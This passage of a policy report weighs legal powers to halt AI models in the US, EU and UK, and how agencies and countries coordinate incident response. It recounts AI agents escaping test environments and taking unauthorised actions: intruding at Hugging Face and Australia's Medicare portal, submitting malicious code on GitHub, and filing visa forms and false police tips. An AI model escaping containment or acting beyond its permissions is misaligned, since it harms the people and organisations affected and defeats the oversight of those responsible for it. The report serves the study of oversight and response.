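So the AI Office was investigating in October in the everyday sense, but had not opened a formal proceeding by early December. Constantin reported that the requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

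By 4 December, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement, and the Commission was still reading the answers to its first formal questions. Commerce had gone from a tip to a worldwide shutdown in about one day. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, because the July agents had stopped long before it had any powers. It was deciding whether to punish a past failure, so it had time to be careful. But the AI Office has never had to handle a model that was still doing damage, so the inquiry doesn't show how it would respond to one.

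### The disputed exemption for research

The Commission must also show that the AI Act covers these incidents despite its exemption for research, testing and development before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out during tests, and lawyers told journalists in October that the Act therefore did not cover the incidents.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data about how a system performs at its intended purpose. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even though the agents attacked a real company, because OpenAI intended the test to stay inside the laboratory.

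The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of developers whose models pose the greatest risks. These developers must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Mentioning development would serve little purpose if it were entirely exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to rest on the same argument. A company already selling other models in Europe would find it harder to claim that its laboratory is wholly outside the law, especially if the test involved a model on the market or a closely related model.

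The companies can argue that a duty to assess a product's risks does not require them to run every experiment safely, and that legislators exempted research to keep regulators out of it. No court has decided the question. Until one does, a developer that receives an urgent request about an internal model can dispute the Commission's authority, and the two sides could spend the first days of an emergency on that legal dispute instead of on containment.

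### Britain's general emergency power

The United Kingdom has no statute that specifically lets a minister halt an AI model, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws in an emergency. These laws can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning or destroying property, so they could almost certainly order a British data centre to disconnect its machines.

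The conditions are strict. An event must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and disruption to money, energy, communications or health services. The measure must be urgent and proportionate, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. Ministers would not have to wait for damage, because the emergency can be one that is about to occur. But an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fall far below the threshold.

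The procedure can be quick. The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging for the King to do so would cause serious delay. The regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. But no government used these powers in the Act's first two decades, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers preferred other laws. Officials would be using them for the first time while dealing with an unfamiliar technology, possibly at a weekend.

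If a model runs in Britain, ministers could order the operator to stop it. If it runs in the United States, they could bar British firms from connecting to it, but the model would keep running. This may partly explain why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis, despite the breadth of the 2004 Act. The Act may be enough for a catastrophe in Britain, but it gives ministers little power over smaller incidents or those abroad.

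The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill fills some of this gap. As introduced in November 2025, it brings large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and lets a minister give binding directions to regulated organisations where national security requires it. The minister could give such a direction well before a national emergency. The direction would affect a model only through the data centre or service that runs it, because the bill does not regulate AI developers as such.

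### The case against fast powers

A power that takes effect within a day leaves little time to find out whether the government is mistaken. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The company said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Sacks said the same technique made a cyber weapon operable. Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge which account was right.

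If the government was wrong, its mistake did considerable harm. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the withdrawn model, and Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the shutdown also took a tool away from people who defend computer networks. Any estimate of whether a stop is worthwhile should include that loss, since defenders can't use a security model to find new flaws while it is offline.

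Lobbying is a related danger. Rasser complains that "a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary" set off the order. The competitor, Amazon, sells its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. Its motives may have been good, but no independent body checked its claim before the government acted on it, and the next informant may have no stake in the company it reports.

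The power to order a stop can also be misused for political ends. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that this had never happened to an American company. The Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. The government would have sent the same letter whether it was acting on a sincere security concern or a grudge.

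Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's two designations, which were made under separate laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

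The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the laws differ, but a company still can't predict whether a court will question a claim of national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that some commentators had expected the designation to fail its first legal challenge. The rulings also came five and six months after the Pentagon acted. Courts can grant temporary relief sooner, but at that pace a final judgment on the June order would have come around the end of the year, months after the 18-day shutdown ended.

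Powers to order a stop quickly can also discourage developers from cooperating. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) observes that the government issued its order even though Anthropic had given it an early look at the model and worked with it to reduce the risks. A developer's lawyers may conclude that it is better to tell officials less, so a power meant to speed up the government's decision could delay notification.

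*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey from early 2025, even before these events, in which 24 American specialists rated 11 kinds of measure for giving developers better incentives in general. Restrictions imposed by government came out among the least promising. A measure that is poor at improving incentives can still be useful for stopping something already under way, though.

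### Expiry, courts and reasons

Most critics of the June order want to improve the government's power to order a stop rather than abolish it. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Under Rasser's proposal, which has the most specific deadlines, an independent agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless it received outside validation and a written determination within 30 days. Companies could go to court at any point. The agency could also choose something milder than a ban, such as a patch with extra monitoring for a narrow flaw, or restricted access for a more serious one.

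Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough to judge a frontier model because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run before the model's release. This is persuasive for a case like Amazon's tip, but less so for an internal model that the agency has never seen, or for harm that keeps doubling during the review. A statute could limit that growing harm by letting officials order a stop during the review, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the agency confirmed it. A mistaken order that the agency didn't confirm would then interrupt service for three days.

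The deadline for written reasons may be too long. If Commerce had had a 30-day limit in June, it could have lifted the controls on day 18 without ever explaining them. A one-page public summary within a day or two would be a modest requirement. Egan suggests it could cover the nature of the threat, what the company has to do to end the order, and whether other models have the same weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that officials can publish the level of capability that triggers a review, much as they publish performance limits for chips, and keep the tests classified.

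American law already has a model for court review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed a state to hold back a film before a court had ruled, but only briefly. The censor had to bear the burden of proof and either license the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and the court had to decide promptly. This sequence would suit an emergency stop, since the government could act first but would have to justify itself quickly. Anthropic's draft would instead involve the court before the government acts, which protects the developer better but delays the measure. Nobody knows whether AI models count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

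| Power or proposal | Who orders the stop | What officials must show | Role of courts | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no public evidence | Limited, afterwards | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Department of Homeland Security | Catastrophic harm from a deployed model | Expedited, afterwards | Not specified in published summaries |
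| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before the stop | For the court to set |
| Rasser's agency (proposed) | Independent agency | A credible, acute threat | Available throughout | Lapses without a written determination in 30 days |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate | Afterwards | None fixed |
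| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | The King or a senior minister | A serious, urgent emergency | Afterwards | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval |

Of the powers already in force, Britain's Act is the broadest and has the strictest expiry rule. Conner would go further and let Congress override an order, which might suit a restriction lasting months but is too slow for one lasting days.

Even a carefully written statute could be misused. The Pentagon relied on a statute for the designation that the appeals court upheld, and a biased official can still meet deadlines and complete the required paperwork. Protection against misuse depends more on who checks the evidence. Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, but concedes that the centre is not independent enough today because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security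 the power to order a stop, but require it to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first.

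## Coordination between agencies within a country

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consult two other senior officials before ordering a shutdown. That might prevent a mistake, but officials in all three offices would have to be available and briefed before Homeland Security could act. An incident would probably also involve a technical institute, the police and at least one regulator.

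### Why several agencies can be slower than one

Several agencies have more staff and powers than one, but they can take longer to respond, often because nobody has settled who leads. If eight agencies all try to keep each other informed, 28 pairs of offices have to talk, compared with seven if they communicate through an agreed lead agency. Engineers at the company at the centre of the incident also have less time to fix the flaw when they must answer the same question from five agencies.

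Some agencies hold information they can't pass on, such as classified intelligence or details of a police investigation. California's SB 53 allows but does not require the state's Office of Emergency Services to forward incident reports to the federal government, and the office must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face intrusion, in which two companies each held half of the evidence, shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. Two agencies could end up in the same position if the victim reports to the police and the developer reports to a regulator.

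Agencies' duties can also overlap, which mostly wastes time, or leave gaps, which can mean that nobody does the work. In the Medicare case, more than a week passed before the prime minister's office learned of the incident, and nobody seems to have had the job of asking what a stray AI agent meant for other departments.

Finally, each agency may hold back because it expects another to step in. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann set out the standard model of this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

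### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose any one of N agencies could deal with an incident. If at least one acts, they all gain a benefit b. Each agency that acts also incurs a loss c, which might be staff time, a lawsuit or the blame for a false alarm. We assume c is smaller than b, so an agency on its own would always act. When there are two or more, each would prefer another to act.

Diekmann looked for an equilibrium in which all the bodies behave alike and each acts with some probability. Let q be the probability that any one body stays out. A body that acts gets b − c for certain. A body that stays out gets b unless all the others stay out too, so on average it gets b × (1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise every body would choose the better one. This gives

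q^(N−1) = c/b

and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that nobody acts is q multiplied by itself N times:

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If acting costs 30% of the benefit, the results are as follows:

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |

Each additional agency might act, but its presence also makes the others more confident that they can stay out. The second effect is slightly stronger, so the chance that nobody acts rises slowly towards 30% as agencies are added.

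*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as the volunteer's dilemma model predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. The model is therefore better evidence that each agency will be less likely to act when there are more of them than that adding agencies makes it more likely that none will act.

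It also leaves out much about how governments work. Agencies talk to each other, so a duty officer who wonders whether CISA is handling an incident can phone and ask. A law can assign a task to one agency, which in effect reduces N to one. Agencies can also act later if nobody else has, so the usual result is probably delay rather than inaction. Nor are agencies interchangeable, since one that understands an AI model may have no power to stop it.

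Some agencies also want to act because they get credit for it. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI in August with no sign of reluctance. Agencies are more likely to wait when the work is tedious or risky and wins little praise, such as calling every frontier developer on a Saturday to find out whose agents are in an organization's servers.

The formula suggests a simple remedy, which is to make acting easier. If the burden of acting were 10% of the benefit instead of 30%, the chance that none of five bodies acts would fall from 22% to about 6%. The burden is lower, for example, when an official can make a first phone call without a minister's approval.

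### The American arrangement

A 2016 presidential directive had already divided the United States' response to cyberattacks among agencies. It put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker, Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support. This division suits an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face reasonably well, but it fits less well when an agent files visa forms or sends the police a false tip without hacking anything. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists other control incidents of this kind, such as an agent moving physical machinery or making payments without permission.

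In the autumn of 2026 the White House added a new layer, beginning with the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

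1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others

These reports go to the company's own board. A board committee may well help a company notice incidents sooner, but none of the four layers includes reporting them to a public authority.

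The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Both run very large cloud businesses, so in an emergency they might have to cut off machines running someone else's agents.

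Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research head Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

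The Super Intelligence Force answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority or budget. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and other groups. That job is much broader than incident response and doesn't necessarily include directing the response to an incident.

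Anthropic's disclosure of the visa forms led to the Force's first "action" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By 9 October the Force had told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

No process yet existed for making such a report. The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, where it adopted a charter and assigned Michael to design the process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards). The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science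 advisers and started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling the government's approach (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, issued a day after the meeting, offered companies a separate channel to each agency. In Hoefer's view, the Force is interested in incidents of all kinds, while the guidance concentrates on cases in which the model itself crosses a boundary. The guidance does not treat an outsider tricking the agent into crossing one as the primary cause of a control incident.

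The distinction between incidents where a person directed an agent and those where no one did is reasonable for analysis afterwards, but a poor basis for choosing whom to call. Investigators often learn late whether a person was directing the agent, so a company often can't tell which channel is the right one when it needs to report. Until the government merges the channels, it would be safer for a company to use all of them and for the agencies to sort out the duplicates.

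Companies also have reasons to be guarded with some of the people involved. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the escaped agents. Michael works for the Pentagon, which was still in court with Anthropic in the autumn over the supply-chain designation. A general counsel at Anthropic might reasonably ask who else will read a candid report. A reporting process run by an agency with no case against any developer would avoid this problem, but that agency would have less power to insist on a reply.

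### What existed by December

The Force changed its tone in November. It recommended that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and it called for less duplication in reporting rules. Accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, describes them as companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, while *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post from the software vendor Emergent, describes them as AI companies. Protection for victims would help a hospital report a break-in, but would do little for the developer whose own agent had broken in.

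A presidential memo issued in December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and eases liability for companies (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*).

Michael's process was apparently still in development in mid-November. On 3 December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) listed incident reporting and the government's response among the subjects on which the Force had yet to make recommendations. So about two months after the demand for immediate disclosure, a developer had guidance and several possible recipients for a report, but no single agreed procedure.

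| Body | Part in an AI incident | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy and presses companies to disclose | No statutory authority or budget |
| Emil Michael | Designs the reporting process | Unfinished in mid-November |
| CAISSI | Tests models and takes voluntary reports | Small budget, no permanent leader |
| NSA | Tests models and takes voluntary reports | Much of its information is classified |
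| CISA | Warns and helps infrastructure operators, and takes voluntary reports | Cannot order private owners to fix their systems |
| FBI | Investigates crimes | May have no suspect if an agent acted alone |
| FTC | Investigates companies | Usually acts after the event |
| States | California takes mandatory reports, and attorneys general investigate | High reporting threshold |

CISA would do much of the practical work if an incident spread, because it deals with water companies, hospitals and other likely victims. It had about 3,400 staff at the start of 2025 and about 2,500 by autumn. During the federal shutdown that October, the Department of Homeland Security planned to keep only about 900 of them at work. If all 900 had responded to an incident with 200 victims, there would have been four or five people for each victim, and fewer after accounting for shifts and the agency's other duties.

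CISA has been preparing with the staff it has. In November it gave them guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). The guidance, which borrows terms from military and intelligence planning, can save time because staff know what to find out before the director asks. But because it is an internal document, it can't settle what CISA should do while the NSA, the FBI and the Force are working on the same case.

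Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told two House subcommittees that Congress needs to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). Congress, unlike the Force, could give one agency a lasting duty to lead and the money to do it. A president can appoint a lead agency within a day, but that president or the next can replace it just as quickly.

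*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse to serve as a single point of contact. It would collect information about dangerous AI capabilities from developers and other sources, and pass the important reports to the agencies able to respond. The proposal covered capabilities rather than incidents, but the same office could handle both. Companies would not have to work out which agency is responsible, and someone would be more likely to see related reports together.

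### Divided authority in the EU

European laws assign more of the roles in advance. Alongside the AI Office, national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems built for a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. Under NIS2, organizations in critical sectors report cyber incidents to national response teams or other national cyber authorities. Organizations must report most breaches of personal data to data protection authorities within 72 hours.

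Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a Belgian hospital and copies patient records. The hospital has 24 hours to warn the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium and 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the developer discovers on the third day that its model was responsible, it has five more days under the voluntary code to tell the AI Office. The Belgian authorities would have the hospital's evidence from the first few days, while the AI Office might know nothing until day eight. Someone would still have to notice that the reports were about the same event.

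Each of these bodies has a clear job, but none of them can direct all the others. National security also remains the responsibility of each member state, so intelligence services stay outside the arrangement. Some of the formal channels between these bodies are slow. A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it, but the AI Act gives the Office up to 30 days to supply that information, which is fine for a product investigation but too slow while an agent is spreading.

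In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the data protection rules. This would reduce the hospital's paperwork. It would speed up the response to an AI incident mainly if developers' reports also went through it and someone read all the reports together.

In July, the EU had an advantage over the United States because the AI Office was an obvious recipient for incident reports, which lets a developer that wants to report do so faster. OpenAI reported to it promptly even though it may not have had to. The United States has a different advantage, since the president can order federal agencies to work together, while the Commission would have to persuade national authorities.

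### PHP2Shell

The PHP2Shell emergency of October 2026 affected PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and was too widespread for any one body to handle. Security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. They reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers, who shipped emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws faster than website owners could install the fixes, though this was not strictly an AI incident because no AI system had caused harm.

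Researchers and maintainers normally keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, but word of these flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. They accepted some disruption to reduce the risk of an intrusion, and each could decide for its own site without waiting for others to decide.

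By 26 October, five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The break-ins show that working attacks existed. It is less clear how much the response helped, because the flaws may have been hard to exploit at scale, and a careful intruder can stay hidden for much longer than five days.

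Several groups shared the work because each controlled a different part of it. Only the maintainers could issue an official fix, and a site's operator or hosting company had to install it before the site was protected. Public agencies could spread the warning and help those who were struggling. In the United States, CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix their systems, but it can only advise a newspaper or a shop.

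The leak also shows a drawback of coordination. Telling more people early lets more of them prepare, but any of them might leak the information. If everyone who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. A government that wants to bring in dozens of agencies and operators before a fix exists should expect the news to get out, and should have a public warning ready.

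### Central command and local action

The case for central command is strongest when a single action can stop an incident. If one developer's agents are attacking fifty hospitals, a call to that developer could stop them all, if somebody knows whose agents they are. A lead agency that collects reports from all the hospitals is more likely to work that out than fifty IT departments working separately. The agency can also settle conflicts, such as when the police want to watch an intruder and the victim wants to shut it out.

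PHP2Shell was closer to the opposite case, in which thousands of owners each have to act. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described both extremes in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). The result depends on the best single effort for some public goods and on the worst for others. If 50 owners each have a 95% chance of fixing their machines in time, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 8%. Even one failure matters a great deal if an AI agent can survive on any one machine and spread again. If it can't, only the two or three owners who fail will be harmed.

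Local responders can start before anyone at the centre understands the event. Hugging Face did so in July, and would have lost time by asking permission. Local action also continues if one body fails. A single lead agency may be short of staff, badly informed or wrong, and if it gives a mistaken order, everyone makes the same mistake at once.

Responders that seem independent may share the same weakness. Fifty hospitals that use the same security supplier will all miss an attack that the supplier misses. Local responders can also hinder each other. One hospital may wipe machines that hold evidence another needs, or publish a warning that reveals to the attackers what defenders know.

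A government can name a lead agency to collect reports, identify the developer and make decisions that affect everyone, while still leaving owners free to disconnect their own machines. Which decisions owners can make alone should depend partly on who bears the consequences. A hospital can reasonably decide to close its own appointment website, but a network operator that wants to cut off a whole region should usually ask first.

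The lead agency also needs a deputy. Suppose the deputy must take over after two hours of silence from the lead, and each agency has an independent 10% chance of failing to respond. The chance that neither responds is then 1%, compared with 10% for the lead alone. This avoids the volunteer's dilemma because both agencies know in advance when each must act. If harm doubles every 12 hours, waiting two hours for the lead would increase it by about 12%.

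## Coordination between countries

A lead agency has authority only inside its own country, but an AI agent can reach almost any machine connected to the internet. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, the logs were in the United States, and Australian officials could not have switched off the agent. OpenAI could not have repaired the flaw in the portal.

A cross-border incident is easier to end when whoever runs the agents notices it first. On 28 July, monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) flagged unusual traffic from a test of American models. Some of the agents had been taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations since 25 July, including on GitHub, an American code-sharing platform. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute ended every run within an hour of the alert, and later notified GitHub and contacted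 other affected parties. It needed no foreign help to stop the agents because they were running on its own machines. The maintainer of one software project caught and rejected an agent's malicious code, but had no obvious way to trace it to a British government laboratory.

### Why a border adds delay

An official in the victim's country first has to work out whom to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who know most about testing models often lack authority and the officials who have it lack specialists. The paper lists CAISI, the Treasury, the State Department, the NSA and five other bodies or pairs of bodies that could contribute on the American side. A Belgian duty officer who calls the wrong one at night could lose hours while the message moves between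 offices.

Once the victim's government reaches its foreign counterpart, it can ask for help but usually can't order it. For example, the European Commission's powers to fine a developer or recall its product would not stop an agent running in California. Prosecutors who need foreign records also usually have to ask for them, under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

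Governments and companies may also withhold evidence. An agent's logs can contain details of how a developer trains its models, which competitors would like to know. They can also contain details of an unpatched software flaw, which another government could use for spying. American officials might hesitate to send such logs even to an ally.

These delays add to the domestic ones. If a warning has to pass through three extra offices and each takes eight hours, harm that doubles every 12 hours grows fourfold during those 24 hours.

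### When an accident looks like an attack

If an American company's agent escaped during a test and disabled machines in Chinese hospitals, investigators in Beijing would see a skilled attack from American servers and could reasonably suspect the American government. Participants in RAND's exercise faced the same uncertainty from the American side, and their advice on China depended on how they resolved it.

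CNAS (2022) warned that weapons on high alert could misidentify a routine incident as an attack and even respond automatically. It noted that nuclear forces in both countries still required a human decision, but some shipboard defence systems did not. In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides keep to this, automatic retaliation becomes less likely, but a person could still mistake an accident for an attack.

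A phone call may not settle the matter, because a government that was attacking would also say it was an accident. The call is more convincing if it comes with something an attacker would be unlikely to give away, such as a working way to block the agent. Suppose Chinese officials think an attack and an accident are equally likely. They judge that the United States would hand over a working block in 90% of accidents but in only 10% of attacks. Once the block arrives and works, the probability of an attack is

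(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that another government's account of an AI incident is true. If they would expect that government to offer a bare assurance whether or not its account was true, receiving one leaves the probability at 50%. A crisis line for AI incidents therefore needs engineers who can supply and check technical details, as well as diplomats.

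### The line between Washington and Beijing

The best-known crisis line is the one that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Soviet diplomats in Washington had sent their messages by telegraph runner, according to a June 2024 article in Lawfare. The article proposed an "AI hotline" between the United States and China, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines.

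The crisis lines between China and the United States have a poor record. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a collision between military aircraft near Hainan in 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A second line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and China left it unused during two disputes in 2022 and 2023.

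In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a separate channel for AI incidents. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House described the channel as being for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council described it as being for "AI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may be only in wording. But if American officials take "SI", or "super intelligence", to mean the most advanced models, they may not think that a failure in an ordinary AI system warrants using the channel.

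Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The presidents met in Shenzhen later that week, but Bessent's public summary, as AsiaOne reported it, did not mention the channel. The two countries have agreed to create the channel but have not shown that it would be staffed at all hours.

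Elmgren and Koh would limit such a channel to technical facts about dangers that both countries share, such as stolen model weights or loss of control. Reporting would be voluntary. The State Department would run the American end with CAISI's support, and China's Foreign Ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Both sides would also use the channel for routine exchanges, which would show whether it still worked before an emergency.

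An incident channel between CAISI and Chinese officials could exclude clearly hostile acts by a state, which would be handled elsewhere. This would make an agreement easier to reach, but at the start of an incident both the sender and the recipient may be unable to tell whether the act was hostile. A CAISI official might not know what American intelligence agencies are doing, and Chinese officials would realise this. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a broader arrangement with both civilian and military groups, modelled on a maritime agreement between the two armed forces. It would develop shared definitions, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A broader dialogue could include people who know about military operations, but it would give each government more reasons to suspend it.

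### What else exists in late 2026

Britain, the United States, seven other countries and the EU belong to a network of AI safety and security institutes that dates from 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In July 2026 its members completed their first joint guidance, which covers how to evaluate models and compare the results (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The network, which does not include China, exchanges research and has no published role in emergencies. In a crisis its main value may be that specialists in member countries already have each other's contact details.

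Cybersecurity teams are much closer to an emergency service. Hundreds of them belong to FIRST, an association founded in 1990, and can use it to warn each other and ask for help within hours. The EU also has a network of national teams. Parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must staff a contact point around the clock, which can ask another country to preserve data before anyone deletes it. The United States is a party, but China and Russia are not. These contacts can handle a break-in by an AI agent much like any other break-in. They would be less useful for a stray visa application, and they usually cannot order a developer to stop.

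The OECD collects AI incidents from news reports and has published a common format for describing them. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework publishes companies' own descriptions of how they manage risk. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that G7 governments updated the framework in May and discussed sharing incident information at their June summit, but the leaders' final texts did not mention the framework. This work may help officials agree in advance on what to call an incident, but it doesn't provide an emergency contact.

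| Channel | What it does | Can it act within hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Develops evaluation methods | No, apart from informal calls |
| Cyber response teams | Exchange warnings and help with break-ins | Yes, but usually without power over developers |
| Budapest Convention contact points | Preserve evidence for criminal cases | Yes, between parties |
| OECD incident work | Collects news reports and standardises descriptions | No |
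| G7 Hiroshima framework | Publishes companies' accounts of their risk management | No |
| US–China incident channel | Should carry direct alerts | Unproven, with no published procedures |

### Lessons from three earlier crises

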